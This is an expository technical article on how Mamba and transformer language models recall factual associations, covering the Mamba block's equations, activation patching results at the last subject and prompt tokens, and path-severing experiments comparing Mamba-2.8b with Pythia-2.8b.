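# Locating and editing factual associations in Mamba language models

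## Fact recall in transformers and the parts of a Mamba block

Mamba is a neural network architecture for language models, which Gu and Dao introduced in *Mamba* (2023). A Mamba model reads text from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and after each token it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, also predict the next token, but they use attention, which lets each token draw directly on all earlier ones. Mamba has no attention and instead carries information forward in a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates at every token.

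Transformers and Mamba models both complete "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball". The prompt does not contain that answer, so it has to come from the weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same across prompts. Researchers who study factual associations try to find which weights supply the answer, in which layer, and at what point in the sentence. Knowing this should also make it possible to edit the weights so that the model answers "soccer" for Jordan but still gives the right sport for everyone else.

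By the end of 2023, researchers had a fairly detailed account of how transformers recall facts. That account relies on attention heads and separate MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, small two-layer networks that process each token on its own), neither of which Mamba has. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tested how much of the account applies to Mamba. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, returned to the question with finer tools and more models.

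### Facts, prompts and residual states

This section uses the notation of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which writes a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. For (Michael Jordan, plays, basketball), the prompt states $s$ and $r$, and the experimenter checks whether the model predicts $o$. The two most important tokens in the prompt are the last subject token, "Jordan", which distinguishes the name from others such as Michael Jackson, and the prompt-last token, "played", from which the model predicts the answer.

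A model can also get an object right without having stored it. If the prompt opens with a story in which Jordan gives up sport for chess, the model can copy "chess" from the text. Gu and Dao tested this copying ability by training small two-layer models on sequences of 256 symbols, in which a pair such as "Harry Potter" occurs once and the model has to produce "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. Mamba still did this perfectly on sequences of a million symbols. This test measures reading from the prompt, since the pairing can be new in every sequence. The experiments on factual recall leave the object out of the prompt, so the model cannot copy it. The distinction is easy to miss with Mamba because people describe its recurrent state as a memory. That state starts empty each time and holds what the model has read in the current prompt, whereas stored facts are in the weights.

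Transformers and Mamba both keep one vector per token, the residual state $h$. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that word piece. Each layer takes the residual state as input and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual state of the prompt's last token into probabilities for the next token.

### The transformer account

A transformer layer adds two things to the residual state of token $i$:

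$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{attn}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{mlp}_i^{(\ell)}$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP term depends on the state $u_i$ of that one token:

$$\mathrm{mlp}_i = W_{down}\,\sigma(W_{up}\,u_i)$$

$W_{up}$ maps the vector to a larger inner width, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $W_{down}$ maps the result back to the width of the residual state.

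In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed reading this formula as a lookup table. Each row of $W_{up}$ is a key, and how well the incoming state matches it sets the activity of one neuron. That neuron's column in $W_{down}$ is the value it adds to the residual state. Meng and colleagues adopted a looser version, in which no single neuron has to stand for a fact. They treat the whole of $W_{down}$ as a linear associative memory. Multiplying it by a vector $k$ for "Space Needle" gives $W_{down}k \approx v$, where $v$ pushes the prediction towards "Seattle". On this view, one small correction to the matrix should replace one fact. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), computes such a correction.

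Meng and colleagues tested where GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. For 1,000 factual statements, they added noise to the subject's embeddings, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored individual internal states to see which ones raised that probability again. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and attention outputs only 1.6. They hypothesized from this that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject once its name is complete, and that attention in the upper layers copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt.

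Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, filled in the intermediate steps. They studied GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters), each on roughly 1,200 prompts that it already completed correctly. They describe recall in three stages.

1. **Subject enrichment.** In the early layers, MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the residual state at the last subject token, whichever attribute the prompt is going to ask for.
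2. **Relation transfer.** Information about the relation moves to the prompt-last token.
3. **Attribute extraction.** In the upper layers, attention heads at the prompt-last token use the relation to pull the matching attribute out of the enriched subject state.

The evidence for the order of the last two stages comes from attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen tokens. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the non-subject tokens lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the effect in earlier layers.

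To measure enrichment, the researchers converted the residual state at each layer into a ranking over the vocabulary, as if it were the final layer, and counted how many of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's raw embeddings scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the final share came from the layers. Zeroing out MLP and attention updates separately showed that the early MLPs were the main source.

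This measure is rough because it counts related words as well as attributes. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's list includes "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", as it should. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's list has "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

The two accounts differ somewhat on where transformers store facts. Meng and colleagues place them in the middle MLPs, while Geva and colleagues give a larger role to the lower MLPs and the attention heads. In their study, the heads performed the extraction in about 70% of the predictions and often had subject-attribute pairs encoded in their own parameters. Both explanations involve components that Mamba does not have under those names.

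### One token through a Mamba block

Gu and Dao built Mamba by merging a recurrent layer with the transformer's MLP into a single unit, the Mamba block, and stacking copies of it. Take the token "Jordan" as it arrives at layer $\ell$ with residual state $h_i^{(\ell-1)}$. In the notation of Sen Sharma and colleagues, the block computes:

$$a_i^{(\ell)} = W_a^{(\ell)}\, h_i^{(\ell-1)}$$

$$c_i^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{SiLU}\big(\mathrm{Conv1D}(a_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, a_i^{(\ell)})\big)$$

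$$s_i^{(\ell)} = \text{selective-SSM}(c_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, c_i^{(\ell)})$$

$$g_i^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{SiLU}\big(W_g^{(\ell)}\, h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

$$o_i^{(\ell)} = W_o^{(\ell)}\big(s_i^{(\ell)} \otimes g_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + o_i^{(\ell)}$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means entrywise multiplication. Every $h$ on the input side comes from the previous layer. Sen Sharma and colleagues print the first equation with $h_i^{(\ell)}$, which must be a slip, because that vector is the block's output and their general formula for the block takes states from layer $\ell-1$. The equations also omit the normalisation steps that Gu and Dao place between blocks.

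The block maps the incoming vector $h$ to two vectors, $a$ and $g$, each twice as wide. In Mamba-2.8b, the 2.8-billion-parameter model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied, $h$ has 2,560 entries, while $a$ and $g$ each have 5,120. So $W_a$ and $W_g$ have shape 5,120 × 2,560, and $W_o$, which maps the result back to the original width, has shape 2,560 × 5,120.

The first copy goes down the Conv+SSM path. A short convolution combines the current token's $a$ with those of the three tokens before it, so the vector at "Jordan" already contains some information from "Michael". The result passes through SiLU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The selective SSM (state space model) then mixes in information from all the preceding text and outputs $s_i$.

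The second copy goes through the gate path, which uses no information from other tokens. Its output $g_i$ scales $s_i$ channel by channel (a channel is one of the 5,120 entries). Where $g_i$ is near zero, little of that channel reaches $W_o$. SiLU has no upper limit, so the gate can also amplify a channel.

Sen Sharma and colleagues compare the Conv+SSM path to attention. The comparison holds as a first approximation, because this path is the only route by which information moves between tokens inside the block. The path also transforms the current token, whose own $c_i$ enters the recurrence and contributes directly to $s_i$. This would happen even in a prompt one token long.

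### The selective recurrence

Each of the 5,120 channels runs its own small recurrence, with a state $z$ of 16 numbers. For one channel, and writing $c_i$ and $s_i$ for that channel's single values:

$$z_i = \bar A_i\, z_{i-1} + \bar B_i\, c_i, \qquad s_i = C_i\, z_i$$

$$\bar A_i = \exp(\Delta_i A), \qquad \bar B_i = (\Delta_i A)^{-1}\big(\exp(\Delta_i A) - I\big)\,\Delta_i B_i$$

$\bar A_i$ sets how much of the old state the model keeps at this token, $\bar B_i$ how much of the new token it adds, and $C_i$ what it reads out. "Selective" means that these quantities change with the text. $B_i$ and $C_i$ are linear functions of the current token's full 5,120-entry vector $c_i$. The step size $\Delta_i$ is the sum of a learned constant and another linear function of $c_i$, passed through a function that keeps it positive. The matrix $A$ is diagonal, is learned in training, and is the same for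 every token.

The decay $\bar A_i$ still varies from token to token, because $\Delta_i$ multiplies $A$ inside the exponential. Gu and Dao considered making $A$ depend on the input as well, but guessed that this would perform about the same and left it out for simplicity. Endy and colleagues write the same relation as a learned base raised to the power $\Delta$, which shows that the input affects only the exponent.

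A stripped-down case shows what $\Delta$ does. Give the channel a single state number and set $A=-1$ and $B=1$. The recurrence becomes

$$z_i = e^{-\Delta_i} z_{i-1} + (1 - e^{-\Delta_i})\,c_i$$

A channel with $\Delta_i = 0.01$ keeps 99% of its old content and takes in very little from the new token, while one with $\Delta_i = 5$ keeps less than 1% and is set almost entirely by the current token. In the full model, the 16 numbers in a channel have separate entries in $A$, which Gu and Dao initialise to $-1, -2, \dots, -16$, so they decay at different rates from the start of training.

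Substituting the recurrence into itself gives the output at token $q$ as a sum over everything that came before:

$$s_q = \sum_{k \le q} C_q \Big(\prod_{i=k+1}^{q} \bar A_i\Big) \bar B_k\, c_k$$

The factor in front of $c_k$ works rather like an attention weight from token $q$ back to token $k$, and later experiments use this similarity. Unlike an ordinary attention weight, it contains a product over all the tokens in between, so a single token with a large $\Delta$ can erase a channel's record of the subject before the sentence ends. A transformer's last token can attend to "Jordan" regardless of which tokens come between them.

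Most of the block's parameters lie outside the recurrence. The three projections, $W_a$, $W_g$ and $W_o$, hold 13.1 million entries each, about 39 million in total, while the recurrence has roughly 2 million parameters. If facts take up much room in the weights, these projections are the first places to look.

### Mamba-2 and the hybrids

Dao and Gu (2024) revised the block mainly for speed in *Transformers are SSMs*. In Mamba-2, the diagonal matrix $A$ is a single number times the identity, so all the state numbers in a group decay at the same rate. Each group, called a head by analogy with attention, covers 64 or 128 channels, whereas Mamba-1 treats each channel separately. The state per channel grows from 16 numbers to 64 or 128, and the block computes the recurrence's parameters in parallel at its start. The new block is two to eight times faster, and its recurrence is mathematically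 a form of linear attention (attention without the softmax step) in which the decay acts as a data-dependent mask.

Mamba-2 also adds a normalisation just before the output projection, which *Transformers to SSMs* (2024) explains as a remedy for instability when training larger models. The overall structure stays the same. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the Mamba-2 block in the same order as above: a local memory of recent tokens, a state update with input-dependent decay, a gating term, and an output projection. $W_o$ therefore stays at the end of the block, which matters for carrying results from one version to the other.

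Pure Mamba models have no MLPs, but many hybrid models released by 2026 combine Mamba blocks with attention layers and separate MLP layers. Even the small model in *From Markov to Laplace* has an MLP after its Mamba layer. Hybrid models therefore have the components that the transformer account of fact recall describes, but where they store facts is a separate empirical question.

### The models compared

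Sen Sharma and colleagues ran every experiment on both Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. Pythia-2.8b belongs to a suite of 16 models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe in *Pythia*. The layer counts and widths come from the suite's description and from the official Mamba package, *mamba-ssm* on PyPI. Hugging Face configuration files for one fine-tuned descendant of each model match these figures and also list the inner widths.

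| | Mamba-2.8b | Pythia-2.8b |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 64 Mamba blocks | 32 layers, each with attention and an MLP |
| Width of the residual state | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Inner width | 5,120 | 10,240 (in the MLP) |
| Route between tokens | convolution over 4 tokens, then a recurrence with 16 state numbers per channel | 32 attention heads |
| Projection back to the residual state | $W_o$, 2,560 × 5,120 | $W_{down}$ (in the MLP), 2,560 × 10,240 |
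| Training text | about 300 billion tokens of the Pile | about 300 billion tokens of the Pile |

Mamba-2.8b has twice as many layers as Pythia-2.8b because two Mamba blocks contain about as many parameters as one transformer layer. Layer 46 of Mamba-2.8b therefore corresponds roughly to layer 23 of Pythia-2.8b.

Pythia-2.8b is a fairly good match for Mamba-2.8b. Both models learned from the Pile, a public collection of English text, and both use the same tokenizer, so a subject's name splits into the same tokens and its last token falls in the same position. Gu and Dao report that Mamba-2.8b performs better, averaging 63.3% on a set of standard language benchmarks against 59.1% for Pythia-2.8b. Pythia also runs attention and MLP in parallel in each layer, so an MLP does not receive what attention fetched in that layer, whereas in a Mamba block $W_o$ acts on a product that already includes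 what the Conv+SSM path has just brought in.

Endy and colleagues studied a wider range of models: Mamba-1 with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters; Mamba-2 with 130 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion; and Falcon-Mamba. Their main transformer was GPT-2, and they added Llama 3 and Mistral as a check.

### The datasets

Nearly all the prompts come from two collections of facts. One is COUNTERFACT, which Meng and colleagues built partly from Wikidata and which has 21,919 edit requests. Each request gives a subject and relation, the true object $o$, and a false object $o^*$ that an editor should write in its place. It also includes paraphrases of the prompt, and prompts about neighbouring subjects whose answers should not change. Sen Sharma and colleagues used the first 2,000 records for their editing experiments. Endy and colleagues used COUNTERFACT to study information flow,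 and kept only the 672 triples that all their models completed correctly, so that differences between models could not come from differences in the facts.

The RELATIONS dataset, from Hernandez and colleagues (2023), groups subject-object pairs into 47 relations, of which 26 are factual and the rest concern linguistic patterns, common sense and bias. To locate facts in Mamba, Sen Sharma and colleagues drew 400 examples from six of the factual relations: the city a place is in, a country's capital, a person's occupation, an athlete's sport, a company's headquarters and the company behind a product. All six have short, name-like answers, and most depend heavily on recognising a proper noun, so the results may not hold for dates, quantities or facts that take a sentence to state.

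### Which matrix could stand in for the MLP?

Without its convolution and recurrence, a Mamba block would be close to a gated MLP, with two projections up, a multiplication, and a projection down. The full block combines these parts with the operations that move information between tokens, and each of its three large matrices resembles $W_{down}$ only in some respects.

$W_g$ processes each token separately, as an MLP does, and its output never enters the Conv+SSM path of its own block, but it can only scale what that path produces. $W_o$ resembles $W_{down}$ in shape and position, since it projects a wide inner vector down and writes to the residual state, but its input already mixes the current token with earlier ones. $W_a$ is the least like an MLP matrix, because its output at "Jordan" feeds into the recurrence and can affect "professionally" and "played" within the same layer. Since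 Mamba has no MLP layers, one of these three matrices may play the role that $W_{down}$ plays in a transformer, or they may share it.

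## Activation patching: which layers and tokens carry the fact

Before comparing the three matrices, Sen Sharma and colleagues asked at which layers and tokens Mamba's answer depends on the subject. They used activation patching, also called causal tracing, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and measures how much the answer changes. Each state belongs to one layer and one token, so repeating this for every state shows where the information that determines the answer is at each stage of the computation.

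### Three runs and one ratio

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "Michael Jordan professionally played". The experimenter saves the states $h$, $a$, $s$ and $g$ for every layer and token, and records the probability of "basketball", $p(o)$.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model reads "Pelé professionally played". It now favours "soccer", and the probability of "basketball" falls to $p^*(o)$.
3. **Patched run.** The model reads the Pelé prompt again, but at one layer and token the experimenter overwrites its state with the one from the clean run. The model computes everything that depends on that state as usual and gives "basketball" the probability $p^*[\leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)}](o)$.

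The indirect effect (IE) of the state is the share of the lost probability that the patch brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p^*[\leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)}](o) - p^*(o)}{p(o) - p^*(o)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "basketball" has probability 0.62 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.44 in the patched run. Then the IE is (0.44 − 0.02) / (0.62 − 0.02) = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. An IE of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the full probability. Meng and colleagues left out the denominator, so their effects are in percentage points. Their strongest average effect for a single residual state at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL was 8.7 points, a little under half of the 18.6 points that corruption removed.

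In Mamba, if the experimenter restores Jordan's residual state at the last subject token after layer 20, the recurrences from layer 21 upwards carry it to "professionally" and "played". The patch does not undo the information about Pelé that layers 1 to 20 have already passed to those tokens. If the patched model answers "basketball" anyway, that information was not enough to make it answer "soccer".

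### Swapping the subject instead of adding noise

Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's embeddings with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The method is sensitive to the noise level. With noise at one standard deviation, the answer's probability hardly fell, so a patch had little to restore.

Sen Sharma and colleagues swapped the subject for another instead of adding noise to its embeddings, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Noisy embeddings don't occur in training, so they may disrupt the model's internal mechanisms as well as remove the fact. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". On clean prompts, the attention heads that copy the answer gave "Mary" 0.58 of their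 attention. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda replaced that "John" with "Mary", the heads worked normally and picked "John". Restoring the clean activations of the earlier heads that direct them then recovered the original answer completely (1.04, where 1 is full recovery). Under noise, the same step recovered only about half (0.49).

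The choice between noise and swapping also matters for factual recall. On 145 pairs of prompts, Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, and across window sizes this peak was two to five times higher than the one from swapping. They do not conclude that results from noise are illusory, and swapping gave sharper results on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J. Still, the effect sizes that Meng and colleagues measured in GPT-2 are not directly comparable with those from Mamba, so a comparison needs a transformer baseline with the same corruption.

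Swapping detects only what differs between the two prompts. The Jordan and Pelé prompts both ask for an athlete's sport, so a state that encodes "the answer is a sport" is much the same in both runs, and patching it has little effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make the same point in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds the components that distinguish the two people but misses those that indicate the answer is a country. The map for Mamba therefore shows where the model distinguishes one subject from another, but reveals very little about where it works out the relation.

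Names can also differ in token length. Zhang and Nanda chose substitutes with the same number of tokens, so every position had a counterpart. Sen Sharma and colleagues list the same relation, a different subject and a different answer as conditions for their substitutes, but not equal length. When lengths differ, only positions with the same role, such as the last subject token, have an obvious counterpart.

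### Two sites in Mamba-2.8b

Sen Sharma and colleagues patched Mamba-2.8b on 400 facts from RELATIONS, pairing each fact with a random one from the same relation. Patching the residual state $h$ gives a high indirect effect (IE) at an early site, in the early to middle layers at the last subject token, and a late site, in the late layers at the last prompt token. Up to about layer 46 of 64, restoring the state at the last subject token has a strong effect, while restoring it at the last prompt token has almost none. Above layer 46 this reverses, and the IE at the last prompt token jumps to 1.0. The switch is sharper than in Pythia-2.8b.

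Some of this pattern would appear in any model that reads left to right and predicts from the last token. At layer 0, the prompt-last token has the same embedding in both runs, so patching it gives an IE of exactly 0. After the last layer, the model predicts from that token's vector alone, so patching it gives an IE of exactly 1. Patching the last subject token after the last layer gives an IE of 0, because no layers remain to carry its information to the end of the prompt. A late site is therefore inevitable. The experiment also shows that the switch happens about 70% of the way up and within a few layers, and that before it, the information is concentrated at the last subject token. The subject's information could have moved to "professionally" much earlier, since Mamba's recurrence can carry information forward at every layer.

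Sen Sharma and colleagues then patched the block's output $o$, its Conv+SSM output $s$ and its gate output $g$, restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time.

| State | Early site (last subject token) | Late site (prompt-last token) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual state $h$ | strong | strong |
| Block output $o$ | strong | strong |
| Conv+SSM output $s$ | weak | strong |
| Gate output $g$ | weak, but stronger than at the late site | very weak |
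| MLP output in Pythia-2.8b | strong | weak |

The result for $s$ matches the account in which attention fetches the answer at the end of the prompt. It is a little less clear than the table suggests, because later in the paper Sen Sharma and colleagues describe both $o$ and $s$ as having strong effects around layers 20 and 21 at the last subject token. They cite the patching maps and an experiment that severs paths inside the block, and that experiment does show a role for $s$ at that token.

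The weak effects of $s$ and $g$ at the early site are hard to interpret because the block multiplies the two. For example, if both were 2 in one channel of the Jordan run and 0.1 in the same channel of the Pelé run, the products would be 4 and 0.01. Restoring only $s$ or only $g$ would give 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, which recovers about 5% of the difference, although restoring both would recover all of it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the general case as an AND gate, where the output needs two components together and restoring either one alone appears to do nothing.

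The gate may carry part of the fact despite the weak early effect of $g$, because $g$ is multiplied by $s$ and may need the matching $s$ to express the fact. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that if a patch leaves the answer unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but this does not follow when the patch replaces only one factor of a product. Patching in the other direction, from the Pelé run into the Jordan run, would help settle whether the gate carries part of the fact, because damaging either factor damages the product.

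### The difference from Pythia

Pythia-2.8b, tested on the same 400 facts with the same kind of corruption, also has an early and a late site. Its MLP outputs have an effect at the early site but not at the late one, whereas no state in Mamba has a strong effect at the early site only. Mamba's gate comes closest, but its effects are very weak.

The contrast arises partly because $o$ contains everything that a Mamba block writes to the residual state. Its counterpart in a transformer is the sum of the attention and MLP outputs, which would also be expected to act at both sites, so the effect of $o$ at both sites does not distinguish the architectures. They differ in that a transformer's layer output is a sum of two terms that can be patched separately, one of which acts early, while Mamba's is a single product whose factors do not split the effects between them in that way.

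The window size complicates the comparison because ten layers are about a sixth of Mamba-2.8b's 64 blocks but almost a third of Pythia-2.8b's 32 layers. Restoring the same share of Mamba would take 20 blocks. Sen Sharma and colleagues used windows in Pythia because restoring one layer's MLP or attention output showed barely any pattern, and Meng and colleagues had used them in GPT-2 XL for the same reason.

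Restoring a window of layers together can have a larger effect than restoring each layer separately and summing the results. Zhang and Nanda tested this on MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, joint restoration gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum. They suggest that a joint patch keeps corrupted information from flowing through the window, and that several layers may together complete a step that none of them can complete alone. Either mechanism would favour the model whose window covers a larger fraction of its layers.

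Endy and colleagues ran into a related problem when they blocked information flow in nine-layer windows. Nine layers make up 37.5% of the layers in their smallest models, and those models lost far more of the answer's probability than the larger ones did. They suggested that window size might explain the difference and recommended smaller windows for smaller models.

For Mamba, the weakness of $g$ is therefore less certain than it looks in the table. A window of 20 blocks might raise its effect at the early site enough to resemble a modest version of the effect of Pythia's MLPs. It is much less likely to remove the late effect of $o$ or $s$. Windows also blur the location, so a peak at layer 20 in the maps for $o$, $s$ or $g$ means that the effect comes from somewhere between about layers 15 and 25.

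### The scale and the averages

The IE uses probabilities, but a model's layers add to the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to one logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. In the invented example, "basketball" rises from 0.02 to 0.62. A patch that covered half of that distance in log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$) would bring the probability to about 0.15, for an IE of 0.22. Maps based on probability therefore have steeper edges than the underlying change, and this could explain part of the sharpness at layer 46.

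The measure also affects how much the last subject token stands out. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects in GPT-2 XL with swapped subjects and found that the last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, and 1.22 times when they measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. The same comparison for Mamba would show how much the early site's concentration on the last subject token depends on the measure.

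Measuring effects in probability also makes it hard to detect states that suppress the right answer. In the invented example, "basketball" has a probability of 0.02 in the corrupted run and cannot fall below 0, so the lowest possible IE is −0.02 / 0.60, or about −0.03. A state at the early site that strongly suppressed "basketball" would look like one with no effect.

Averages over 400 facts hide differences between individual facts. Meng and colleagues found single prompts in GPT-2 XL for which the last subject token was not decisive. The model retrieved the maker of "Windows Media Player" at the token "Windows", and its answer for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric" did not depend on "Electric". The six relations in the Mamba experiment include both of these types, a company's headquarters and the company behind a product. The layers with the strongest effects also vary between facts.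 *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J one at a time, using the same normalised ratio as the Mamba study. Many facts had their strongest effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, which editing methods target because of the average.

### Carrying a fact and storing it

The patching results support the claim that residual states at the early site carry the fact. This is weaker than the statement on Sen Sharma and colleagues' project page that the early site "suggests that the LM stores the fact in these states". A residual state, like the recurrent state, lasts only as long as the prompt, so it cannot store a fact. Patching also leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not directly test what they store.

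The step from a state to the weights that produced it is not straightforward. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a state from layer $N$ of the clean run has already received clean input from every layer below. When the experimenter restores Jordan's state at layer 20, the patch delivers the combined output of 20 blocks, plus whatever they collected from "Michael". At least three accounts fit a high IE at that point:

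- The blocks up to layer 20 have already written "basketball" into the state, and later layers only move it.
- The state identifies Michael Jordan but contains nothing about sport yet, and blocks between layers 21 and 46 look the sport up at the same token.
- The state identifies Michael Jordan, the recurrence carries that identity to the end of the prompt, and the late blocks retrieve the sport there.

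In all three cases the patch restores "basketball", because the model can compute the answer from the restored state. Patching $o$ narrows the possibilities a little. It replaces what ten blocks add and leaves the corrupted state below them in place, so a strong effect at the early site means that those blocks write decisive information. That information could be the sport or a clearer identification of the person. Hase and colleagues make a similar distinction for transformers. Tracing shows where representations carry factual information during a run, but they found that these locations barely predict which layer is best to edit.

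A high IE also shows only that a state is sufficient in one context. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers are needed in two transformers, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 2,000 COUNTERFACT prompts for each model. They passed the subject's representation through a chosen subset of layers and gave the skipped layers states from a prompt about a different subject. They then searched for subsets, or paths, from which no layer could be dropped without losing the right answer. Counting the embedding as a step, the paths averaged 5.91 steps in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, and 33.1% of the paths in LLaMA and 78.6% in Qwen skipped layers in between. For about 80% of the facts in both models, the search also found a different, deeper path that led to the same answer.

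The researchers could not tell whether the models use the deeper paths in ordinary runs. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that each fact is stored in one layer or one block of neighbouring layers. If recall in Mamba works similarly, averaging over many such scattered paths would produce a smooth band of high IE across its early and middle layers.

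## Severing paths inside the block: which projection mediates recall

Restoring the gate output $g$ has only a weak effect, but the gate's role remains unclear because $g$ acts only through its product with $s$. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they restored the whole residual state at one layer and stopped one path inside every later block from responding to the change. Meng and colleagues had used this method on GPT-2 XL to separate the role of the MLPs from that of attention.

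### How to sever a path

Suppose the experimenter uses the Jordan and Pelé prompts again and wants to know how much the gate matters at the last subject token.

1. The model reads the Pelé prompt, and the experimenter saves the gate outputs $g_i^*$ at the last subject token in every layer. The asterisk marks values from the corrupted run.
2. The model reads the Pelé prompt again, and the experimenter overwrites the residual state after layer $\ell$ with Jordan's, as in ordinary patching.
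3. In the same run, the experimenter also holds the gate outputs at that token at the saved Pelé values. The layers up to $\ell$ would have produced those values anyway, so this changes only the blocks above $\ell$.
4. The fall in IE, compared with the run without step 3, measures how much the answer depended on the gate responding to the restored state.

The steps for $s$ and $o$ are the same. Severing $o$ severs $s$ and $g$ as well, since a block can change the token's residual state only through $o$. In that case, the state at the token after a later layer $m$ is

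$$h_i^{(m)} = h_i^{(\ell),\,\mathrm{clean}} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{m} o_i^{*(k)}$$

The difference between Jordan's state and Pelé's therefore stays exactly as it was at layer $\ell$. Later tokens can still access it, because the recurrence at "professionally" receives the token's residual state through $W_a$, and that path is not blocked. The experiment thus tests whether the information present at layer $\ell$ is enough, or whether later blocks at the same token must process it further.

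### Results at the two tokens

In Mamba-2.8b, averaged over 400 facts, severing any of the three paths at the last subject token substantially lowers the IE of states restored before layer 27 or 28. Severing $o$ lowers it most, followed by $g$ and then $s$. States restored at later layers depend much less on further processing at that token.

This rules out one explanation for the high IE at the early site, at least for the lowest layers. If the blocks up to layer 10, for example, had already written "basketball" into Jordan's state, freezing the later blocks at that token would have little effect. The effect is large, so blocks up to about layer 28 must add something the answer depends on. Between layers 28 and 46, the state at "Jordan" is more or less complete, but restoring the state at the end of the prompt still has almost no effect.

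Meng and colleagues found a similar change with depth in GPT-2 XL when they froze the MLPs at the subject token. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention produced no such transition. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the test on GPT-J. Ordinary patching had shown a strong effect of attention in the earliest layers at the last subject token, but severing suggested that attention was not an important mediator of recall about the subject.

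Mamba's gate shows the opposite disagreement, with a weak effect when restored and a strong one when severed. The multiplication can explain this. In the earlier single-channel example, where $s$ and $g$ are both 2 for Jordan and 0.1 for Pelé, restoring $g$ alone recovered only about 5% of the product. Freezing $g$ alone while $s$ recovers loses about 95% of it. The severing result is therefore good evidence that the gate takes part in recall at the subject token, despite its faint patching map.

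Restoring the state at the last prompt token fully recovers the answer above layer 46, even though every earlier token still holds information about Pelé and the upper blocks keep reading it. Severing $o$ or $s$ significantly reduces the effect for states restored in layers 47 to 50. So the state at layer 47 contains enough for the remaining blocks to produce "basketball", but the next few blocks still have to process it.

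Sen Sharma and colleagues claim that Mamba's switch is sharper than Pythia-2.8b's, based on a corresponding test that freezes Pythia's attention or MLP outputs. Both models' curves average over many facts, so they would slope gently even if each fact switched abruptly but at a different layer. Pythia's gentler slope could therefore mean that each fact switches gradually, or that the switching layer varies more across facts than it does in Mamba. Curves for single facts would distinguish these possibilities.

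### What a fall in IE measures

Severing replaces a contribution with Pelé's instead of only removing it. With $o$ frozen from layer 11 upwards, the blocks keep adding what they would have added for Pelé, possibly including "soccer", to a state that began as Jordan's. A fall in IE can therefore come from missing information about Jordan or from interference by information about Pelé. Freezing $g$ or $s$ alone also creates a combination that occurs in neither run, such as Jordan's $s$ multiplied by Pelé's $g$, and this mismatch alone may cause the block to write something unhelpful.

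In this experiment, the tokens before "played" all belong to the Pelé prompt, whether or not the experimenter restores the state at "played", so the recurrence reaches that token with the same stored content $z_{i-1}$ either way. Any difference between the free and the frozen $s_i$ must come from the current token, through its own input $c_i$ and the values of $\Delta_i$, $B_i$ and $C_i$ that it sets. A fall in IE when $s$ is frozen at the end of the prompt in layers 47 to 50 therefore does not by itself show that the Conv+SSM path fetches the subject's information there, the way attention would.

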